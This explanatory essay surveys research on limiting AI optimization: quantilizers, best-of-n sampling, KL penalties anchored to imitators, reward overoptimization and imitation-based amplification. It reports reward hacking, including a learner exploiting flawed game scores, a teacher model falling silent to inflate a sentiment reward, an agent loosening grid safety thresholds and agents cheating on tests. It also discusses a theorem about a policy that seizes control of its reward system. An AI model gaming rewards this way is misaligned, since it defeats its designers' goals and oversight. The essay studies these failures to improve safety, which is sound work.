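Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In the first, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line on the hill to its right, but the score rewarded being far to the right at each moment. In the second, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned. In the third, a pinball game, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumed the designer did not want.

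For each game, Carey recorded people playing, ranked whole runs by the flawed score, and trained networks by behavior cloning on the top fraction. Quantilizing whole runs keeps risk from multiplying across steps, but the trained network still acts one step at a time and, like any imitator, can drift from the behavior it copies. Carey compared these quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the runs and a reinforcement learner trained to maximize the score.

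The maximizer exploited the flaw in all three games. It parked the car on the right-hand hill without finishing, made the robot lean forward and fall over, and trapped the pinball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on the true objective in every game. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than the imitator.

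These results don't follow the theory closely. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee, but the gain came in the robot task, where people who leaned further also tended to hop better. The theory also assumes exact access to the base distribution, but Carey had only 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games, very little data for training a network. The experiment is good evidence against maximizing a flawed score but weak evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation.

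In a 2026 exchange published by the research organization Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer was still an open problem. But designers can get something similar from a language model without further training.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n means drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. It has a bound much like the quantilizer's, because it can return an output only if that output is among the n draws:

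P(best-of-n returns a) ≤ P(a is among the n draws) ≤ n × D(a).

Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so a hidden harm that averages k under that distribution averages at most n × k. In the toaster example, best-of-10 sends the false promise with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, compared with 10% for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

The two methods differ further down the ranking. The quantilizer always picks from the top 10%, without favoring higher-scoring outputs within it. Best-of-10 picks from the top 10% only 65% of the time, but favors the best-scoring outputs there. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output. When no two outputs have the same score, it returns a with probability F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ, where F(a)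 is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The paper also derives an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model.

Increasing n brings diminishing gains. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen output outscores a single ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 100. Going from 10 to 100 therefore adds eight percentage points, but it also makes the upper limit on the chance of a rare disaster ten times as high.

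Repeated selection is also still a problem, because an agent that picks the best of four candidates at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. That distribution is now a language model, which may do things that no decent clerk would do.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

As n grows, the highest score keeps rising, but the quality of the reply that gets it may not, because that reply is often one that the scorer overrated. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

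*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss from overrated outputs is at most √n × ε, ignoring constants, where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on ordinary outputs. It also proves that the loss grows at about this rate in some tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.1 at n = 25 and reaches the whole scale at n = 2,500. The loss grows more slowly than n-fold because a small average squared error rules out rare, enormous errors, while a small average cost still allows rare, enormous costs.

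In best-of-n, drawing more candidates improves the chance of finding a good one, but it also loosens the limit on how far the machine can depart from the base model. In a quantilizer, drawing more candidates locates the top 10% more accurately without loosening that limit. Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n has the same advantage. It accepts candidates at random, with a probability that rises with their score, and a separate setting limits how much more likely any output can become. They proved that its guarantee does not weaken as the number of candidates grows. On a set of math word problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as more candidates were drawn, while their method kept its accuracy.

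Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They proved that with a well-chosen n it is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge with the true preferences prefers its output to an ordinary one. They also found that it can still exploit the scorer when n is too large, and proposed a variant that provably avoids this. Win rate suits chatbots, which developers often compare in pairs, but it is a poor measure of safety because a catastrophic reply and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss.

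### How caution helps

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unusual answers before choosing the one with the highest score. They train a small network on a model's ordinary answers to predict the scorer's internal activity. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, so they use its error to measure how unusual an answer is and subtract a multiple of that error from the answer's score.

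They tested this on a small Llama model that generated up to 512 answers per question. They trained the caution network only on the math word problems, so the second benchmark, a varied set of hard reasoning tasks, was outside its training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the machine chose | Math, best n | Math, n = 512 | Reasoning, best n | Reasoning, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
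| Score alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Score with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on both benchmarks. But ignoring the score and choosing the most typical answer did nearly as well on the math problems and much better on the reasoning tasks. So a good part of the benefit probably came from staying close to what the model ordinarily does, and using the scorer hurt performance on the reasoning tasks.

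Khalaf and colleagues adjust how strongly the machine relies on the score. In their preferred method, the machine draws n outputs and chooses one at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be chosen. In one simulation, the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of outputs. When n was about 50 or more, the right amount of randomness gave a true reward 10% higher than best-of-n. When the scorer was consistently wrong, the best setting was to ignore the score entirely, which amounts to imitation. To find the right setting, designers need some outputs whose true quality they know.

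### How common is the problem?

Scorers are exploited less often than these examples suggest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of a task and a scorer, with 32 candidate outputs per question. The top eighth of outputs by score were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. But with two of the scorers, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one about 17 percentage points less often than choosing one at random.

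Mathematically, whether a scorer fails depends on how common its large errors are and where they occur. A very high score can come from an excellent output or from a large error. If large errors are extremely rare, as in a bell curve, excellence is the more likely explanation, and drawing more candidates keeps improving the winner. If large errors are more common, then as candidates are added, the highest scores eventually have almost no relation to quality, and the winner is no better on average than a random draw. If the scorer makes its largest errors on bad outputs, the winner can be worse than a random draw.

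Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use a similar idea to choose how cautious to be from the spread of the highest scores. Their method did better than fixed strategies on math, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. Gui and colleagues did not test this method, but they found that a simple measure of the spread of top scores was a poor guide to failure. A sample of outputs with known quality was a much better guide. They used it to limit n for each combination of task and scorer, which raised accuracy by about nine percentage points in the six bad combinations.

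Such checks apply only to values of n that someone has tried. Gui and colleagues proved that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the average result by at most n × δ times the range of the true reward. If the fault affects one output in 100,000, the average result of best-of-32 will be almost the same with or without it, but best-of-100,000 will usually pick an affected output. A shop that has tested its machine with 32 drafts per email therefore knows little about how it would behave with 100,000. The n-fold bound would still hold at 100,000 drafts, but it would rule out very little.

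## Does staying close to an imitator keep a reward-trained AI safe?

Writing 100 drafts of every email and throwing away 99 takes a lot of computation. Developers more often use the scores to train the model itself, so that its first draft scores well. This kind of reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like the quantilizer's, so developers have usually added one by starting from a model that imitates people and penalizing the trained model for moving away from it.

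### Measuring the distance

The usual measure is KL divergence. If D is the imitator and π is the trained machine, then

KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / D(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. Suppose the imitator answers emails about cracked kettles with a refund 70% of the time, a replacement 25% of the time and a request for a photograph 5% of the time. After training on star ratings, the machine gives a refund 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Its distance from the imitator is

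0.90 × ln(0.90/0.70) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.05) ≈ 0.15 nats.

KL divergence measures how far a reward-trained AI is from the imitator. It is the average evidence, per reply the AI writes, that the AI wrote the reply and not the imitator. For a reply of many words, it is the sum of the expected divergences at each word. If the AI sometimes does something the imitator never does, the divergence is infinite.

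The order of the distributions matters because KL(π‖D) usually differs from KL(D‖π). The penalty uses KL(π‖D), which is large when the machine often does things the imitator rarely does.

### Reward minus distance

In the standard recipe, the machine learns to maximize

average score − λ × KL(π‖D),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for it: a model trained on the learned score alone may exploit the score's errors. D is often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, which is still mainly a product of imitation.

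This problem has an exact solution, set out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026). The best policy multiplies each action's probability under the imitator by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the customer whose toaster is out of warranty.

| Reply | Expected stars | Imitator | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
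|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely promise a refund | 4.8 | 1% | 7% | 21% | 99% |
| Offer a discount on a new toaster | 4.1 | 9% | 29% | 48% | 1% |
| Refuse and suggest a repair shop | 3.2 | 30% | 40% | 26% | 0% |
| Simply refuse | 2.0 | 60% | 24% | 5% | 0% |
| Distance from the imitator (nats) | | 0 | 0.37 | 1.29 | 4.54 |

With a strong penalty for departing from the imitator, the machine mostly sends what the clerk might have sent, but with a weak penalty it lies almost every time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the possible loss from training on a faulty score grows as the faults get larger and as the penalty's weight, λ, gets smaller.

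### One rare act can use up the whole budget

Designers can also set a fixed limit on the distance, called a KL budget, which makes the method easy to compare with a quantilizer. A quantilizer makes every action it keeps 1/q times as likely as before, so its distance from the base distribution is ln(1/q). At a distance of 10 nats, q is about 1 in 22,000, and an event with a base probability of one in a million then has a probability of at most 2.2%.

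A machine with a KL budget of 10 nats can do much worse. Suppose it raises the probability of one event from b to p and otherwise behaves like the imitator. Its distance is

p × ln(p/b) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

If b is one in a million and p is 76%, the first term is about 10.3 and the second is about −0.3, so the machine stays within its budget.

| Distance allowed | Highest probability under a quantilizer | Highest probability under a KL budget |
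|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.0003% | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 0.015% | 41% |
| 10 nats | 2.2% | 76% |

The difference arises because a quantilizer limits the ratio by which each action can become more likely, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over everything the machine does. In the example, the event becomes 760,000 times as likely, but the natural logarithm of 760,000 is only 13.5. Even an event that the imitator would produce once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries could reach a probability of about 4%. A machine would use its allowed divergence this way only if the event scored far above everything else, which might happen if the scoring were badly flawed.

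Some other measures of distance are even worse. Total variation distance adds up the differences between probabilities without taking logarithms, so a machine could shift a few percentage points of probability onto something the clerk would never do and barely increase the distance. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the imitator gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize the score, even if the imitator is perfect.

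### What an imitator cannot rule out

That protection works only if the imitator gives the action a probability of exactly zero, which learned imitators rarely do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., Conference on Uncertainty in AI, 2025) examines what happens when a prediction of the clerk replaces the trusted clerk.

Behavior cloning makes KL(clerk‖imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(machine‖imitator) small. Keeping both small doesn't limit KL(machine‖clerk), the distance that matters. Suppose the clerk never threatens customers, but the imitator does so in one of every thousand emails. This adds only about 0.001 nats to the imitator's average training loss. If the reward-trained machine matches the imitator exactly, including the threats, its KL penalty is zero even though KL(machine‖clerk) is infinite.

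A more careful imitator would not solve this. In a situation the archive doesn't cover, a good predictor should be uncertain what the clerk would do, so it has to assign some probability to many actions the clerk would never take. An imitator acting alone would rarely take any of them, but an AI trained for reward can find the one that scores best and take it often.

### Waiting for something new

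Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized imitator that uses the universal prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Their theorem holds for any goal and any event that has never happened before, no matter how decent the clerk is. Once the event occurs, some policy achieves the goal almost as well as possible while staying close to the imitator from then on.

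The proof pairs every model of the clerk with a twin. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until the event happens, then predicts that the clerk will start pursuing the goal as effectively as possible. Its program is Δ bits longer, which is enough to describe the event, the goal, a number that sets how high to aim, and a simple planner. So it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The archive can't change this ratio, because both models have made the same predictions so far.

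When the event finally occurs, the twins together hold at least about a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of goal-pursuing actions at least that fraction of the probability a real goal-pursuer would give it, and so

KL(goal-pursuer‖imitator) ≤ Δ × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × Δ nats.

The machine adds this divergence only once, however long it then continues. If Δ were 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte of code, the divergence would be at most about 6,900 nats, far above a limit of 10 nats for one email. But if the shop allowed an average of 10 nats per email, the machine could imitate the clerk for about 700 emails and build up enough unused allowance to cover it. A separate limit on each email would make this harder.

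More training data hardly helps, since the size of the archive doesn't appear in the bound. With a larger archive, more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one may take longer to describe, but this length grows extremely slowly. "The shop's billionth email" is hardly longer than "the shop's millionth email", though it comes a thousand times later. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

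The theorem matters for safety if an AI could get the most reward by behaving badly, for example by seizing control of the system that issues the reward. It shows that a policy that does this can stay within the allowed distance from the imitator, but not that training would find one, which would take a very capable planner.

Working out what earns reward in a new situation is often easier than working out what the clerk would do there, so a machine that can do the first may not be able to do the second. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognize checkmate in an unfamiliar position, but predicting which move a particular player would make is much harder.

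### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral, an openly available model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student, with a reinforcement learner taking over the teacher's part. A separate program scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the learner received that score as its reward. The learner had to stay within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral over each 256-token conversation.

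With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored its empty replies as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these empty exchanges into the conversation. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that Mixtral itself predicted silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher didn't have enough budget to establish complete silence, but it used nearly all of it moving toward that.

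The team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the same total budget left the 10-nat teacher silent about as often as before and made the 20-nat teacher silent more often. It also halved the average distance per token, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the longer conversations were closer to Mixtral's.

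Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the reward-trained AI teacher was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates. Their estimate is plausible, but nobody has checked it by counting real conversations.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows a reward-seeker steering an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. Silence was probably the best strategy for this score, but that isn't why it is simple, so the experiment didn't test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their reinforcement learner were too weak to test the theorem directly, and that the result was bad rather than catastrophic.

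*ARMOR* (2026) describes a related weakness. The usual penalty applies when a model produces outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but not when it stops producing likely ones. The model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, as long as the reference model already contains them.

### Anchoring to a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the distance from a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the clerk gives it. The twins then lose their influence, because they can't raise an action's probability above what a plausible model in which the clerk behaves normally gives it.

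As long as the clerk's true policy is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the clerk would. A machine is therefore at least as far from the imitator as from the clerk, so if it stays within a given distance of the imitator, it also stays within that distance of the clerk. Suppose the clerk gives a refund with probability 0.70 and the imitator gives one with probability 0.60. A machine that always gave refunds would be 0.51 nats from the imitator but only 0.36 from the clerk.

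If the models disagree too much, no policy may fit within the budget. Cohen and colleagues would then let the machine decline to act and ask for help. The exact imitator is intractable, so a small ensemble of networks might have to replace it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They expect a machine built this way to do its work somewhat better than people, but not to make full use of a superhuman intelligence.

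The remedy corrects for mistakes in the imitator, but not for the weakness of KL divergence as a constraint. If the clerk would do something terrible once in a million emails, a budget of 10 nats, measured from the clerk rather than the imitator, still lets the AI do it with a probability of up to 76%. The budget completely rules out only things the clerk would never do.

### How far a model can go before it gets worse

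For ordinary quality, a model can usually move some way from the imitator before a flawed score does more harm than good. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimized language models against the smaller ones. As the distance grew, the true score rose and then fell, even while the measured score kept rising. With d as the square root of the distance, the true score followed

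d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n, and d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that models trained with and without the penalty had the same true score at any given distance from the imitator, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It also raised the measured score at a given distance, which widened the gap between measured and true quality. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

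Distance is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because it also changes behavior in ways that don't affect the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar gap on safety and summarization tasks, where best-of-n came close to the highest score possible at each distance, while two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short.

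Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a budget the data behind a score can support. In their model, the gain in true quality grows roughly with

√min(K, ln M),

where K is the budget in nats and M is the number of human comparisons used to train the score. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. It describes average quality, so it doesn't tell designers what budget would prevent a rare disaster.

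### When the score has enormous errors

As with best-of-n, the outcome also depends on how common the score's largest errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score at almost no distance from the base model while being no more useful than it.

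For example, suppose an output has a 1/t³ chance of being overrated by more than t points. Outputs overrated by more than 1,000 points are then one in a billion. A machine that produces them 1% of the time gains at least about 10 points on average, at a distance of about 0.15 nats from the imitator. If it instead produces outputs overrated by more than a million points, it needs to do so only once in 100,000 replies for the same gain, and the distance falls to about 0.0003 nats, which is too small for any reasonable penalty to discourage this.

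Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the reward errors are not heavy-tailed and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes the model more useful without limit. The two reward models they tested showed no clear sign of heavy tails. For one of these models, the researchers searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of divergence from the imitator and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points.

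But true quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, which shouldn't happen under these conditions. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the score's errors are related to quality in practice, so that the outputs it overrates most also tend to be bad. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### Limiting a capable optimizer

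The penalty also has a theoretical case behind it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a very capable agent that pursues a fixed score for outcomes. In one example, the agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. Designers could fix this flaw, but there are too many others to list. Under the paper's assumptions, a score safe enough for such an agent would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want.

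They then add a KL penalty that keeps the agent near a safe starting policy. They prove that with any information about people's wishes, however little, some combination of score and penalty strength does better than the starting policy alone. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because a penalty that is too weak leads to catastrophe and one that is too strong wastes the agent's abilities.

The theorem doesn't give designers a way to find the right strength. Its starting policy is safe because it has no information about its surroundings and is therefore too incompetent to cause a disaster. A model that imitates people has a great deal of information about the world, so its safety depends instead on how those people behave and how accurately it copies them.

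### Developers are dropping the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a penalty of this kind. This is no longer true of published training recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes leaving out the penalty as common practice. Its developers removed it to make training less restricted and found that this caused neither instability nor overoptimization. According to *ENIGMA* (2025), the penalty is off by default in one of the standard methods in TRL, a popular software library for training language models.

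Other developers still use the penalty selectively. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) leaves the penalty out of its main method because training for complex reasoning often requires a large departure from the original model. These are only the published recipes, and the companies with the most capable models may do something different.

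Part of the reason is that the scores have changed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from predicted human preferences to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. A model can train on these rewards for much longer before it starts to exploit them. That makes the penalty less necessary for mathematics, but a program can only verify what someone has written a check for, and agents sometimes pass tests by cheating.

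Models can still learn to exploit preference scores. When Baldo and colleagues trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while performance on outside tests eventually declined. They then had a language model read samples during training and write new penalties for bad habits that the score seemed to reward, which sustained longer training and improved the results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes another method, which steers training toward solutions where small changes to the network barely affect the score, because the score tends to be more accurate there. This method outperformed a KL penalty in a range of experiments.

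Many developers who keep the penalty now use it mainly to make training stable. *fg-expo* (2026) weakens the penalty when a model is failing at its tasks and strengthens it when the model is succeeding. This is a sensible way to help the model explore, but it could be the opposite of what safety requires, since a model that can't do a task honestly has the most to gain from a shortcut.

The reference model can also change. *ARMOR* tested penalties that measured distance from the best version of the model so far, instead of from the original one. Resetting the reference can improve training, but it gradually removes the tie to human conduct. If a reply becomes a hundred times as likely in each of three rounds between resets, it ends up a million times as likely as it was under the original imitator, while the penalty in each round measures only the change since the last reset.

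## How capable can an AI become by imitation?

A shop that starts training its machine clerk on star ratings wants better replies than the human clerk would write. Imitation alone seems unable to supply them. If a perfect copy and its demonstrator start in the same situation and other people treat them alike, everything that follows is equally likely for both:

P(outcome | copy acts) = P(outcome | demonstrator acts).

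This equation is the safety argument for imitation when the outcome is a disaster. It also limits what a copy can achieve, because a copy of someone who could never find a cure for Parkinson's disease will never find one either. But the equation assumes one demonstrator, one attempt, and no more time than the demonstrator had. Designers can get more out of a copy by changing any of these, and each change affects safety differently.

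### Averaging out mistakes

Learning from many people doesn't raise the ceiling by itself. Suppose k people contribute equally to the training data on every kind of question. A perfect imitator of the mixture behaves like one of them picked at random, so its average score R is the average of theirs:

R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k,

which can't exceed the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this and then show that a small change at the time of use gets around it. The change is to lower the temperature, a setting τ that turns each probability p into one proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1 the imitator is unchanged. As τ approaches zero, it always takes its likeliest action, which amounts to a majority vote among the people it learned from.

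For example, suppose a customer asks shop clerks which of seven spare lids fits an old teapot. Each clerk names the right lid 40% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. A model that exactly copies these probabilities is also right 40% of the time. Sampling at temperature τ = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so the model is right 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%, of the time. As τ approaches zero, its accuracy approaches 100%.

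Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained networks to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, limiting each network to games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. For the first network, that is a 500-point lead over the best players it was trained on, enough for an expected score of roughly 95% against them. But the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than the other two.

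The likely reason is that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, so a vote among them had less to correct. Lowering the temperature improved the weakest network's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, mostly through large gains in a few positions, as would be expected if the network had stopped blundering. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

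Sampling at low temperature can let an imitator outperform the people it copies, with little harm to the safety argument. The imitator does what people most often do, so rare crimes become rarer, but common faults become universal. If most clerks tell customers that the system is down when it isn't, the imitator will do so every time. Rare kindnesses, such as warning a customer about a recalled heater, also disappear.

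### Combining what many people know

People don't contribute equally on every question, because lawyers write more about law and plumbers write more about pipes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, work out when this helps. For two authors a and b, an imitator can outperform both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0,

where r is how well an author answers question x and g is that author's share of the text about it. In other words, authors have to write more about what they know better than the other does.

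Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained a small language model on their writing. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When each expert knew as little as 1% but wrote mostly about that specialty, the model could still become highly accurate, given enough experts. The team also studied questions that no expert could answer alone. One expert might know which town a company comes from and another who governs that town, and a model that has learned to chain facts can name the governor.

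Combined knowledge weakens the safety argument more than averaging does. The training text shows how chemists and shipping managers behave, but not how anyone would behave with the knowledge of every profession, because nobody has it. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has gained total control over humanity, but each of those humans knew only what one person can know. An imitator might still behave like a decent and extremely well-read person, but the data contain less evidence about what such a person would do.

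### More time and more attempts

Suppose a copy works 100 times as fast as the clerk, and the shop runs 1,000 copies. In one hour they do 100,000 hours of work, or about 50 working years. Each action is as human as before, but a mistake that the clerk would make once in a million hours now happens about every ten hours. Extra copies help only with work that can be done in parallel, so work that has to happen in order gains only from the extra speed.

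Many attempts at the same task can achieve things that no person would manage in a lifetime. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A mathematician with a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a certain proof on any try would probably never find it, but 50,000 tries by copies of the mathematician would find it with probability 99.3%. Someone or something then has to recognize the successful attempt. A program can do this reliably for a formal proof, but choosing the answer with the best star ratings would often select a flattering lie. As with best-of-n, the safety guarantee weakens as the number of attempts grows.

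### Amplification

Christiano proposed using the copies to help the person they copy. In his scheme, called iterated amplification, the demonstrator improves from one round to the next:

1. A model learns to imitate a person answering questions that take about an hour.
2. The person gets a harder question and many copies of the model. The person divides the question, sends the parts to the copies, and puts their answers together.
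3. A new model learns to give directly the answers that the person and the copies gave together.
4. The person gets copies of the new model and a harder question still, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the shop's owner asks why returns have doubled this year. The clerk can't go through every order in an hour, but could have one copy compare products, another compare couriers, and another read the complaints. If the clerk hands out ten parts in each round, then after six rounds the model's answers represent 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 hours of work, or about 550 working years. The hope is that the result will still be safe, because every decision is one that a decent person would make in an ordinary hour.

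Errors are one obstacle. Suppose 1% of the parts are wrong and any wrong part spoils the answer. A question with two levels of division involves 111 pieces of work, and its answer will be right 33% of the time. With three levels, there are 1,111 pieces, and the answer will be right about once in 70,000 tries. The person therefore has to check the parts, perhaps by asking for each one twice. The new model must also be able to reproduce in one go what a whole team worked out, which may take more thinking than its designers allow.

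Tasks that are each decent can also add up to bad conduct. One copy might list customers over 80 who live alone while another drafts a letter to trick them, and the first copy isn't shown the letter. Only the person who divides the question sees both tasks, and in later rounds that role is mostly filled by a model predicting what the person would do.

The most basic assumption is that hard questions can be divided into pieces small enough for someone to answer without understanding the whole. The evidence is indirect, because most experiments test whether one model can combine skills it learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but almost always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learned to solve chains of three to five problems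 only if they had already seen examples of chains of two. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on whole tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills might not be enough for whole tasks.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) report a more encouraging result in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They used reinforcement learning to train models to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The models could then handle more numbers than in training and find solutions with unfamiliar structures, although some lopsided structures remained difficult. The failures in *OMEGA* are also less worrying than they first appear, because in amplification a person shows how to divide the question. But none of these experiments shows that a question at the frontier of research can be divided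 into hour-long pieces.

### Can a copy learn as people do?

Someone who studies a subject for a year can do things that no series of strangers, each working for an hour, could easily do. Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes to build on the safety of imitation by copying a particular person very faithfully. Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the copy has to predict only the person, not the outside world the person reacts to. This requires recording the person in a carefully controlled environment.

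The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an AI copy of a person would lack the person's ability to keep learning, and made the full argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and developers then usually freeze them. When a person learns, the brain itself changes. To imitate that learning, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce what happens to another system as that system's weights change over millions of steps. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the learning itself well enough to continue it for years and build a field that isn't in its training data.

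An ideal imitator that considered every possible computer program could discover the rule by which Joe learns, but a real network can only approach the best approximation that a fixed network can produce. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of steps of learning lead to is to carry them out.

The obvious reply is that a model can take notes. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it a linear algebra textbook. To write each word, the model must read the book and its own notes afresh in a limited number of processing steps, using weights that have never absorbed the basic concepts. Byrnes predicts that it would make no progress beyond the book. A commenter replied that the model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early processing steps, which would help it get further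 on later readings. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, and the result may depend on how new the subject is. Models already do hours of skilled work in unfamiliar software projects, though Byrnes would call that recombining old knowledge.

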